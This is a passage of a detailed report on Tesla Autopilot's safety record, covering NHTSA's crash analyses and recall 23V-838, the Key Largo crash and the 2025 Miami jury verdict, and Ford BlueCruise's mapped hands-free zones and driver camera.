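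Eleven of the cars had detailed records. None of their drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before the collision, although every car had registered hands on the wheel during the approach. Only two of the drivers had received an alert in the last five minutes. Unlike the driver at Culver City, these drivers were apparently keeping their hands on the wheel as the car required, yet they failed to react to flashing lights in their lane. Their crashes are stronger evidence against the torque check than a crash in which the driver ignored it.

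All 16 crashes happened on controlled-access highways, the roads Tesla had designed Autosteer for. Restricting Autosteer to those roads would not have prevented any of them.

NHTSA then widened its review to 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. For 446 crashes up to August 2022, its staff studied videos, data logs and crash recorders in depth. For the other 510, over the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some. Carmakers had to report these later crashes to the agency under its Standing General Order of June 2021, which covers crashes involving driving automation.

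The agency published the results when it closed the investigation on 25 April 2024. The breakdown comes from NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

| Type of crash | Jan 2018 to Aug 2022 | Aug 2022 to Aug 2023 | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Car left its lane after the driver unintentionally switched off Autosteer | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
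| Car lost grip on a wet or slippery road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Not relevant, or too little information | 195 | 294 | 489 | 16 |
| All | 446 | 510 | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA set aside 489 crashes, which left 467. Those set aside included 165 in which another vehicle was at fault, 131 with too little evidence, and 75 involving a test version of Full Self-Driving, a more ambitious Tesla package that NHTSA was still investigating separately in March 2026. In its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA wrote that foreseeable misuse had played "an apparent role" in at least 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people.

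**Frontal collisions.** NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the 143 frontal crashes it studied in depth.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

At 70 mph, a driver with the reaction time and braking assumed earlier needs to notice a hazard at least 3.8 seconds before reaching it to stop in time. The 59 drivers in the first two rows therefore had time to stop completely, as did some in the third row. In the 135 cases where NHTSA could identify the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash, and 78% did not steer or steered less than a second before it.

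These figures weaken one of NHTSA's reasons for closing its first investigation, which was that most Tesla crashes developed within a few seconds and long distraction was uncommon. The two sets of crashes are not directly comparable because the later one includes only frontal collisions, but long lapses were evidently common in those collisions. The summary says that all 211 frontal crashes left adequate time to avoid or lessen the impact. That goes slightly further than the measurements support, because a driver with less than two seconds could often only slow the car somewhat.

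Two of the crashes NHTSA gave as examples happened where vehicles or pedestrians could cross the car's path. In July 2023, a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway. The crash was fatal and closely resembled those at Williston and Delray Beach. In March 2023, another Model Y, travelling at highway speed in North Carolina, seriously injured a child getting off a school bus.

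Autopilot combined automatic steering with cruise control. A driver who turned the wheel firmly enough could accidentally switch off only the automatic steering. Cruise control kept the car moving at the same speed, so the driver might not realise that nobody was steering. NHTSA closely studied 55 crashes that followed this kind of switch-off, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after it.

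The torque check may have made this mistake more likely, because it required drivers to apply a little force to the wheel, while a larger force cancelled Autosteer. The Culver City driver told investigators that Autopilot sometimes disengaged when he was holding the wheel.

In 145 of the 467 crashes (31%), the car lost grip on a slippery road, usually left its lane almost immediately and often hit a barrier. NHTSA noted that Tesla recommended against using the system in such conditions. These drivers were therefore outside Autopilot's operational design domain because of the weather, whatever kind of road they were on. A map cannot prevent these crashes. The car would have to estimate grip, or at least detect heavy rain, and then slow down or disable automatic steering.

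### What the crash counts leave out

None of these figures is a crash rate. Calculating one would require the number of miles driven with Autopilot on, preferably broken down by road type and weather, and a complete count of crashes. NHTSA did not have a complete crash count or a good way to get one.

Tesla's cars report many crashes automatically, but only if they have a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna. Even then, Tesla receives data mostly when the crash fires an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar device. Airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to American police, so the automatic reports miss most of the rest. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes, some severe, that Tesla had not learned about this way. Tesla's published crash rates also depend on these devices firing, so they leave out many milder crashes.

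Most of the other makers that NHTSA questioned had less automatic reporting and relied on customers to file claims. A higher count of recorded crashes for Tesla than for another brand could therefore reflect better reporting, more miles or a more dangerous system. NHTSA recognised this and based its conclusion partly on what happened in each crash, such as how long the hazard was visible and what the driver did. Those details can show that drivers were not watching, but not how many crashes Autopilot prevented or how often the same drivers would have crashed without it.

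The counts are even less informative about where drivers used the system, because NHTSA's closing documents do not divide the 467 crashes by type of road. The nearest figure comes from the 2022 review, when the agency looked closely at 106 crashes and found that about a quarter related mainly to use in conditions the manual warned about. That quarter includes crashes in rain, snow and ice as well as crashes on roads that were not limited-access, so it is not the share of crashes that a road-type limit would prevent.

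Recent crashes are even harder to classify because Tesla withholds details. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's filing on a fatal Missouri crash shows driver assistance was engaged when a 2024 Model Y left Interstate 35, but that parts of the filing are redacted. The data on a car that crossed a median on Route 55 and killed a man have similar gaps, and the headline *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) does not specify whether the driver was using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving.

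### Weak monitoring and permissive operation

NHTSA's main conclusion was that Tesla had paired a "weak driver engagement system" with "permissive operating capabilities". Autopilot was easy to switch on, steered firmly and worked in many places, which encouraged drivers to trust it. Such a system needs strict checks on the driver, but Autopilot's were lenient. NHTSA called the result a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

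By this reasoning, a maker could fix the problem either by monitoring drivers more strictly or by restricting what the system does and where. Only stricter monitoring would have helped in the 16 crashes into emergency and maintenance vehicles, but either fix might have helped at Warrenton.

NHTSA also sent questions to twelve other carmakers, tested several of their systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier". When a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer, paused the lane centring and then resumed it. Their drivers could therefore stay involved in steering without having to turn the feature back on each time, and were less likely to wrongly believe the car was still steering itself. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", contrasting it with rivals' use of words such as "assist"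 and "team".

The comparison is persuasive on steering but less so on the operational design domain. NHTSA collected information about the domains of rival systems, but its published findings do not list the roads on which those systems would engage, so they provide little evidence on whether Tesla was unusual in this respect.

Other carmakers also monitored drivers poorly, though Tesla may have been unusual in combining weak monitoring with so capable a system. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated 14 partial automation systems, and none met all its requirements for monitoring the driver. If the driver looked away or had no hands ready to steer, the institute wanted both a visual and an audible alert within 10 seconds, then a further alert or an emergency slowdown before 20 seconds. Fortune (2024) reported that systems from Lexus and General Motors met the requirements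 for warnings and that those from Nissan and Tesla came close.

### Recall 23V-838

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in meetings that began on 16 October 2023. Tesla decided on 5 December to issue a recall and filed it a week later. The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, nearly every Tesla with Autosteer built for the American market since 2012. Tesla wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that it was acting "in the interest of resolving" the investigation "while not concurring with the agency's analysis".

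In its description of the defect, Tesla wrote that in certain circumstances the prominence and scope of Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". By "controls" it meant the checks and warnings that keep the driver responsible. Tesla did not admit in the description that the steering, the braking or the choice of roads was defective.

But the same report defined the operational design domain more clearly than Tesla's old manual had. Tesla wrote that Autosteer was "designed and intended for use on controlled-access highways", except when it worked with a separate feature for city streets. After that, Tesla could no longer reasonably argue, as it had to the NTSB, that such limits did not apply to a Level 2 system.

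The remedy was a software update that Tesla began sending to cars on or shortly after 12 December. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists each of the agency's concerns with the corresponding change.

| NHTSA's concern | Tesla's change | Limits of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers do not realise that Autosteer is off | An option to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk; overriding the steering then cancels the cruise control too, so the car slows noticeably | Off by default in cars already on the road; drivers can turn it on or off, even while driving |
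| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention requirements when approaching traffic controls, such as lights or stop signs | Autosteer still works there |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | Closer monitoring just after activation | Tesla later changed its sensitivity and timing |
| Drivers stop paying attention during the trip | A one-week suspension after three or five forced switch-offs, depending on whether a cabin camera is available | A driver must first be caught repeatedly |
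| Warnings are hard to notice | Larger text, higher on the screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

The first change addresses the accidental switch-offs well when it is active, because drivers are much less likely to misunderstand a car that starts to slow than one that silently stops steering. The drawback, which Consumer Reports found in tests summarised in Jalopnik's *Tesla's Updated Autopilot Still Not Safe Enough, Consumer Reports Says*, is that a driver who swerves around a pothole also loses the cruise control. That may be why Tesla made the change optional, but the drivers most likely to benefit are unlikely to search the menus for it.

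None of the five changes deals with slippery roads. AARP reported that an NHTSA letter about the recall focused on 322 crashes, which matches the total of the 211 frontal collisions and 111 accidental switch-offs. The letter evidently did not cover the 145 low-traction crashes. Tesla later released one update to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning, when tyres lose contact with a wet road, and another for high-speed collisions in turn-only lanes, but did not make either part of the recall.

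The update left Autosteer available outside limited-access roads but added checks on its use. In its report, Tesla promised "additional checks" when drivers engaged Autosteer, while they used it outside controlled-access highways, and as they approached traffic controls. NHTSA later listed only the checks near traffic controls under its concern about off-highway use. Stricter checks near a red light could help a driver who is about to run it, but they would have done little at Williston or Delray Beach, where the trucks had to give way and the Teslas had no light or stop sign ahead.

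Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former NHTSA adviser, pointed out that Tesla's wording did not commit the company to geofencing, the use of a map to restrict where a feature works. Kelly Funkhouser of Consumer Reports then drove an updated Model S and could still use Autopilot on roads that were not controlled-access highways, according to Fortune (2023). She found the other changes difficult to test because Tesla had been vague about them.

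Tesla could have used technology it already had to stop Autosteer from starting outside controlled-access highways. To apply extra checks outside those highways, its cars must be able to tell, at least roughly, when they have left one.

The legal process helps explain why the gap remained. Tesla proposed the remedy. NHTSA "does not preapprove remedies" but monitors how they perform, a spokeswoman told The Washington Post, as quoted in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Controversy Continues After Software Update* (2023). Since Tesla had defined the defect as insufficient controls on the driver, adding more controls could count as a repair even if drivers could still use the feature on the same roads. Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler objected that, until NHTSA did its own testing, every owner using the update was testing it on public roads.

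Nearly all the cars received the software. Tesla had updated 1,821,966 of them (90%) by the end of March 2024 and 2,007,492 (98.8%) by the end of 2025, leaving 23,728 without the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that require a visit to a garage could reach so many cars so quickly. However, these figures count installations and do not measure how many drivers turned on the optional one-pull setting or whether drivers paid more attention.

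### The recall query

NHTSA opened an investigation into the remedy, RQ24-009, the day it closed EA22-002. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes in updated cars, the agency's own preliminary tests, the reversible option, and the updates Tesla had left out of the recall. The investigation covers "usage in environments the system is not designed for", so NHTSA could still ask whether the software should restrict Autosteer to certain roads.

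NHTSA had identified 20 crashes in cars with the new software. Nine were frontal collisions, six happened on slippery roads and five followed an accidental switch-off. None involved a reported injury. The update had not eliminated any of the three problems, though it may have reduced them. In the last year of its earlier review, the agency had counted 216 crashes of these types, about 18 a month, compared with 20 in the four and a half months after the recall. The lower rate may not reflect an improvement, because the later count was preliminary, the software reached cars gradually, and crash reports take time to arrive.

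With the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's engineers could not find a difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* reported this as a finding about the warnings in general, which goes further than NHTSA's letter. The new warnings may still have been better with the camera uncovered. The result matters most for drivers who cover the camera and for older cars that don't have one, since both depend on the steering-wheel check.

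Consumer Reports also found that, although the camera could tell when a driver was looking away, a driver could cover it completely and Autopilot would "still work on all road types without warning". Consumer Reports judged the system of suspensions too unreliable to encourage safer driving. After the recall, drivers could therefore still use Autopilot on almost any road with weak monitoring, the combination that NHTSA had criticised. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Transport Topics that NHTSA's letter showed the recall had done little to solve Autopilot's problems and was an attempt to pacify the agency.

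Better evidence probably exists. In its letter of 6 May 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on and off, for cars with and without the new software, and for details of every crash since the recall, including the type of road. It also asked how many drivers had turned on the one-pull option, how Tesla had tested each change on people, and why it had responded to off-highway use with stricter checks near traffic controls. With those answers, NHTSA could compare crash rates before and after the update and see how many crashes happened outside the operational design domain.

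The public cannot make that comparison. Tesla requested confidential treatment for its entire first response, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). In August 2024, NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla until August 28 to answer the question about its use of human factors research, the study of how people interact with machines. The query still appears to be open in late 2026, more than two and a half years after it began, and NHTSA has published no conclusion on whether the remedy worked.

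## Key Largo 2019 and the 2025 jury verdict against Tesla

Eight weeks after the Delray Beach crash, another Tesla on Autopilot ran a stop sign at the end of a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, and killed a 22-year-old woman standing beside a parked car. Her family and her injured companion sued Tesla for not restricting Autopilot to suitable roads, a step the NTSB could recommend but not require. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered the company to pay them about $243 million.

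### The end of Card Sound Road

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists the facts of the case on which the two sides largely agreed before trial. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his 2019 Model S about 100 miles home from his office in Boca Raton. He had switched on Autopilot and was on Card Sound Road, an undivided rural road with curves, unpaved shoulders and little lighting. People often walk along it, and cars often stop at the side. It ends at a T-junction a few miles from his home.

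McGee was on the phone with American Airlines trying to book a flight, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. He dropped the phone and bent down to find it. The car passed the stop sign at about 62 mph, crossed the junction and hit the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, who were on a date and had stopped to look at the stars. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured.

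McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance the car covered in 11 seconds. Stopping from 62 mph takes about 320 feet with the reaction time and braking assumed for the earlier crashes. Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with a visual alert but no explanation. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react to the alert would have begun braking about 14 feet from the Tahoe.

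### What pressing the accelerator did

The car's cruise control capped its speed at 45 mph on roads that were not highways or limited-access. McGee exceeded the cap by pressing the accelerator. In a Tesla of that year, this overrode the cap and the cruise control's braking but left Autosteer on. When the driver lifted his foot, the cruise control resumed at its set speed. McGee was therefore controlling the speed while the car steered, and he was not watching the road.

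After six seconds of this, and 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed a notice to McGee that the cruise control would not brake. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) counted this notice among four visual warnings and one audible alert in the last 75 seconds. None warned him about the junction or the parked car.

Automatic emergency braking was a separate feature, and the two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled it. Emergency braking and the collision warning could both operate at up to 90 mph, but neither activated.

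Tesla's defence centred on McGee overriding the cruise control by pressing the accelerator, but he would probably have run the stop sign anyway. The cruise control did not stop for stop signs, so with his foot off the pedal the car would have reached the junction at 45 mph while he was still looking for his phone. The car might have braked for the Tahoe, although Tesla's cruise control often failed to respond to stationary objects. The override did make the collision worse, because the higher speed nearly doubled the car's kinetic energy.

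Tesla could have designed the override differently, for instance by sounding a chime when a driver held the accelerator down for a long time on a road like this one. Cancelling Autosteer every time the driver pressed the accelerator would have been riskier, because drivers might not have noticed that Autosteer was off, as happened in the accidental switch-offs that NHTSA later investigated.

### The case against Tesla

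Neima Benavides sued on behalf of the dead woman's estate in 2021. Angulo sued the following year, and the court combined the cases. The plaintiffs also sued McGee, who settled separately. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, Fortune (2025) reported. She let the jury decide whether Tesla had designed the car defectively or failed to warn drivers, and whether it should pay punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim.

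Florida uses two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or "in a reasonably foreseeable manner", which includes foreseeable misuse. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Jurors must also consider the state of the art when the maker built the product, so they should not judge a 2019 car by what engineers learned later.

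The plaintiffs said the car should have kept Autopilot off Card Sound Road, monitored McGee with a camera and braked for the Tahoe.

The owner's manual stated that Autosteer was "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads", but the car let McGee use it on Card Sound Road, a two-lane county road. Mary "Missy" Cummings, an engineering professor who also criticised the wording of the 2023 recall, testified for the plaintiffs. She told jurors that other carmakers already used geofencing to block driver assistance on unsuitable roads but Tesla did not, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says*. Tesla's motion supports her argument. The company wrote that it had "flagged" Card Sound Road for reduced speed, so the car could evidently distinguish it from a highway.

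In the three months he owned the car, McGee had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car disabled Autopilot because he had ignored its warnings. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. On his last trip he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Cummings thought the 2023 recall would "probably" have prevented the crash, because a driver with this record would probably have been suspended from using Autopilot that day. That inference is reasonable, though McGee might have learned to avoid strikeouts.

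Tesla had told viewers in a promotional video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". It had staged parts of the video, and a car crashed during filming. In 2016 Elon Musk said the radar would let a Tesla brake for anything dense in its path, including a truck crossing the road or "an alien spaceship". Two days before the Key Largo crash, he predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the video or heard these remarks, and he did not think Musk had influenced his purchase. The plaintiffs could still use some of this material because the consumer-expectations test concerns an ordinary buyer's expectations. California regulators pursued Tesla over its marketing in a separate case.

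McGee knew that the car was not self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job, but he also thought the Tesla would stop if there was a parked car in front of him. His confusion about the car's limits is more useful evidence than a general claim that Tesla's advertising misled people, because there was little data to support that claim. Cummings acknowledged that she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself.

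The plaintiffs' hardest task was to prove that a different design would have prevented the crash. Cummings and their other main expert, Alan Moore, accepted that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without using Autopilot. Moore also acknowledged that keeping Autopilot off the road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. However, without automatic steering, a car at that speed can drift out of its lane within a couple of seconds, so a driver who knows he has to steer has a strong reason not to search the floor, or at least to look up quickly. That makes the plaintiffs' account plausible, and in a civil case they had to show only that it was more likely than not.

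### The recovered data

Before the crash, the car's computer had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. There was a separate dispute over how the plaintiffs obtained the car's data.

Cummings gave her account in a Bloomberg podcast interview four days after the verdict, which Tesla attached to its motion. She said Tesla had deleted the data and tried to avoid handing it over, and that a digital forensics specialist working for the plaintiffs had recovered it. According to her, the car had detected the end of the road with several seconds to spare but projected a drivable path into the undergrowth beyond. She called Tesla's conduct a cover-up that "bordered on criminal".

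Tesla replied that the plaintiffs' experts had confirmed that nobody had deleted or corrupted the relevant data. It also said that Judge Bloom had found neither bad faith by Tesla nor harm to the plaintiffs' case. She eventually ruled that the issue was irrelevant to punitive damages, since nothing Tesla did after the crash could have caused it. But by then the jury had heard three witnesses on the subject, and she allowed the plaintiffs' lawyers to argue in closing that Tesla's handling of the data showed "consciousness of guilt". Cummings said in the interview that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of the cover-up. Tesla quoted this as proof of prejudice, although she was guessing at the jurors' reasons.

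The data don't prove that the car could safely have braked. Tesla said the detections came from "shadow mode", software that ran in the background to collect information for future features and could not brake or steer. Software that is still being tested may detect a real Tahoe but also many obstacles that don't exist. Using the detections to sound a chime would have been less risky, but Tesla would still have needed to know how often the software was wrong.

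### Tesla's defence

Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. He was speeding in the dark on a road he drove every week, and he had braked for that stop sign dozens of times. He admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been watching.

Tesla also said that no car in the world could have avoided the collision. Emergency braking in 2019 was designed to respond to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and the Tahoe stood sideways beyond the end of the road. Tesla tested that year's top-rated cars and reported that none could have avoided the crash. Its lawyers challenged the plaintiffs to name a car that would have stopped, and the plaintiffs did not try. This is a strong answer to the complaint about braking, and it agrees with what NHTSA and the NTSB had found about crossing vehicles, but it does not address the complaint about the road. The plaintiffs argued that McGee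 might have kept his eyes up if the car had not been steering for him. Automatic steering can be disabled on a county road whether or not the car has emergency braking.

Tesla relied on industry practice to defend its lack of geofencing. It said that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019 and that only the Cadillac CT6 used a map to restrict where drivers could use it. Tesla considered the comparison unfair because Cadillac designed that system for hands-free driving. It also repeated its argument that the driver decides where to use a Level 2 system, and said geofencing would have limited the driving data it could gather to improve Autopilot. Gathering that data has a real benefit, but people beside the road bore some of the risk without having agreed to it.

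To show that McGee was in control, Tesla pointed out that the car had detected his hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds before the crash. Since he was bending down to look for his phone, this also shows how poorly the steering-wheel check measured attention.

The failure-to-warn claim was weaker. Tesla said McGee had admitted at trial that he never read the manual, and Florida courts have held that an inadequate warning cannot be the cause of an injury if the person did not read it. Cummings told the jury that the manual, which drivers opened on the car's touchscreen, was hard to get to. The unread manual helps the plaintiffs' design claim, however, because the main limit on where McGee could use Autosteer was in the manual and so had no effect on him.

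### The verdict

Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reported that the jury deliberated for about seven hours and returned its verdict on 1 August 2025. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, and Tesla had to pay only its share of the compensatory damages.

| Award | Full amount set by the jury | Amount Tesla must pay |
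|---|---|---|
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Family of Benavides Leon, first award | $35 million | $11.55 million |
| Family of Benavides Leon, second award | $24 million | $7.92 million |
| All compensatory damages | $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total against Tesla | | $242.57 million |

The jury awarded $20 million more in compensatory damages than the plaintiffs had requested. Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes, so the size of the verdict depends mostly on whether courts uphold them.

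### Punitive damages and the appeal

Florida allows punitive damages only when a plaintiff proves intentional misconduct or gross negligence by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard than for ordinary damages. Gross negligence here means conduct so reckless that it amounts to conscious disregard for other people's safety. The plaintiffs pointed to how Tesla had developed Autopilot and how it had responded to earlier crashes. Tesla had admitted knowing of eight other collisions in which inattentive drivers had Autosteer on. Bloom told the jurors they could treat earlier crashes as evidence of what Tesla knew, but not of a defect.

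Tesla's best argument against this award rests on a ruling about the Delray Beach crash. The dead driver's estate sued in a Florida state court, making similar complaints that Tesla didn't restrict where drivers could use Autopilot and monitored them poorly. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a state appeal court refused to let the estate seek punitive damages, because Autopilot was "state-of-the-art", complied with industry standards and came with repeated warnings. Federal courts applying Florida law normally have to follow such rulings unless the state's supreme court would probably disagree. Bloom had decided before trial that *Banner* was different, partly because she saw no evidence in it that Tesla knew of the dangers and could have fixed them. Tesla replied that the Banner estate had presented much the same evidence.

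Tesla also argued for a smaller award. A Florida statute limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages "awarded to each claimant", which could mean the jury's full figure or only Tesla's share. Tesla argued separately that the US Constitution barred punitive damages greater than its share of the compensatory damages. If the compensatory damages stand, these different limits would produce very different totals.

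| Outcome on punitive damages | Punitive damages | Total Tesla would owe |
|---|---|---|
| Cap based on the full $129 million | $200 million, below the cap of $387 million | $242.57 million |
| Cap based on Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| One-to-one limit | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| None allowed, as in *Banner* | $0 | $42.57 million |

Michigan Public (2025) reported that the two sides had also made an agreement before trial about limiting punitive damages, and that they disagreed in the same way about which figure it used. In a 2023 tobacco case, Florida's supreme court compared punitive damages with the reduced figure but did not decide what the statute meant. The comparison gives Tesla reasonable support for the second row.

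In a decision made public on 20 February 2026, Bloom rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

On 9 July 2026, business groups including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed briefs supporting Tesla. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), several groups argued that manufacturers would stop offering new safety features if a jury could punish them for leaving out others. That is a fair concern about emergency braking, where a more ambitious design might itself cause accidents. It is less persuasive about limiting the roads where Autopilot can be used, because such a limit would have left it available wherever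 Tesla had designed it to work.

Florida's attorney general also supported Tesla in the appeal. A bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in a Florida Senate committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can introduce it again, according to Electrek. The appeal appears to be undecided as of late 2026.

### Earlier trials and the legal effect of the verdict

Tesla had won before by blaming the driver. Marquette University Law School noted that in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury found that Tesla was not to blame. Walter Huang had been playing a game on his phone, and his family's case settled before trial. Both suits sought compensation for a driver who had himself behaved badly. Benavides Leon and Angulo had done nothing wrong, and jurors could hold McGee mostly responsible and still award damages against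 Tesla.

The verdict was the first in the United States to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation, according to the law firm WSHB. It shows that a driver's admitted fault, a warning in the manual and a Level 2 label may not be enough to protect a carmaker from liability. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggested that Tesla could no longer count on juries to accept its argument that the driver was to blame.

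A jury's verdict binds only the parties. Bloom's ruling before trial may influence other courts more. She held that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defective because drivers could use it on roads it was not designed for, or because it did too little to keep them attentive. She ruled only that the question should go to trial, and other judges may disagree.

The jury did not necessarily decide that a car must enforce its operational design domain. It heard three theories of defective design and a fourth about warnings, and Tesla says there is no way to tell which ones the jurors accepted. Tesla cites this uncertainty in seeking a new trial, arguing that the verdict must be set aside if the evidence was too weak on any one theory.

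Tesla's argument from industry practice also applies only to cars of that period. In a case about a Tesla built in 2024, Florida jurors would have to consider the technology available that year. The plaintiffs could also cite Tesla's December 2023 recall report, in which the company told NHTSA that Autosteer was designed for controlled-access highways.

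## GM Super Cruise and Ford BlueCruise: hands-free driving limited to mapped roads

Ford introduced BlueCruise in 2021, after General Motors' Super Cruise. Both systems limit hands-free driving to mapped roads, and the car checks that the road is suitable before the driver can let go of the wheel.

How BlueCruise works is unusually well documented because two Fords using it hit stopped vehicles eight days apart in early 2024, killing three people. Ford had approved both roads for hands-free driving, so the crashes give some idea of what restricting the system to mapped roads can and can't prevent.

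### What the map controls

According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E carries a forward camera, five radar units, satellite positioning and a detailed road map from an outside supplier. A torque sensor measures the driver's grip on the wheel, and a camera on top of the steering column faces the driver. Hands-free driving starts only if four conditions hold:

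1. The map shows that the car is in a "Blue Zone", Ford's name for a limited-access highway with detailed mapping, lanes of a suitable width and no bends that are too tight.
2. The forward camera detects lines on both sides of the lane, and the car is centred between them.
3. The driver-facing camera detects that the driver is looking at the road.
4. The driver is holding the wheel, and can let go once the system is on.

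Outside a Blue Zone, the driver can still use automatic steering and cruise control in a second mode that requires hands on the wheel.

| | Hands-free mode | Hands-required mode |
|---|---|---|
| Type of road | Blue Zones only | Any, if the lane is wide enough, well marked and not too sharply curved |
| Checks on the driver | Camera | Camera and steering torque, with a first warning after 15 seconds without torque |
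| Highest cruising speed | 80 mph | 113 mph |

The map therefore limits only where drivers may let go of the wheel. The car can still steer itself on other roads, so a Mach-E driver could turn on lane centring on highways like those in Florida where two Tesla drivers hit crossing trucks. This gives some support to Tesla's argument in the Key Largo case that Super Cruise was an unfair comparison because it is a hands-free system.

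Ford's stricter checks on the driver might still have helped a little on those roads. At Delray Beach, the Tesla stopped detecting torque on the wheel 7.7 seconds before the impact. If the driver looked away at that moment, Ford's camera would have triggered a warning 2.7 seconds before the impact. That would have been too late to stop, but he could have slowed down somewhat.

Ford's Blue Zones covered 97% of controlled-access highways in the United States and Canada by January 2025, according to *NHTSA Expands Investigation Into Ford's BlueCruise Hands-Free Tech* (Hope, 2025). CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford's BlueCruise following fatal crashes* dropped "controlled-access" and gave the figure as 97% of "highways", which would include thousands of miles of road with junctions and driveways. Coverage also depends on the vehicle. *Ford is Planning Huge BlueCruise Update for Some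 F-150 Drivers* (Conway, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Ford was planning a large increase in coverage for owners of the 2024 F-150 pickup.

Ford has also relaxed limits other than road type. The latest version, BlueCruise 1.4, lets drivers of the 2027 F-150 go hands-free while towing a trailer, Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. Drivers passed one billion hands-free miles with the system in the autumn of 2026.

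### A camera on the driver's face

BlueCruise uses the driver-facing camera to estimate where the driver is looking. Only the windscreen counts as the road. If the driver looks elsewhere, the warnings escalate:

1. After five seconds, a message appears and a chime sounds. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the message appears there first and the chime follows three seconds later.
2. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a warning the driver can feel.
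3. Finally the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it can't detect the lane lines.

This check is more direct and faster than measuring steering torque. The Tesla at Delray Beach would have waited about 25 seconds before its first warning. But a car doing 70 mph on a motorway still covers more than 500 feet in five seconds.

The timer's weakness is that a 0.2-second glance at the road usually restarts the five-second count. A driver could look at a screen for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this for an hour without a warning, while watching the road 4% of the time.

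Ford also did not design the camera system to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. The Mach-E has a separate drowsiness warning, but it relies on variations in the driver's steering, so it is unavailable when BlueCruise is steering and the driver has little to do.

### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

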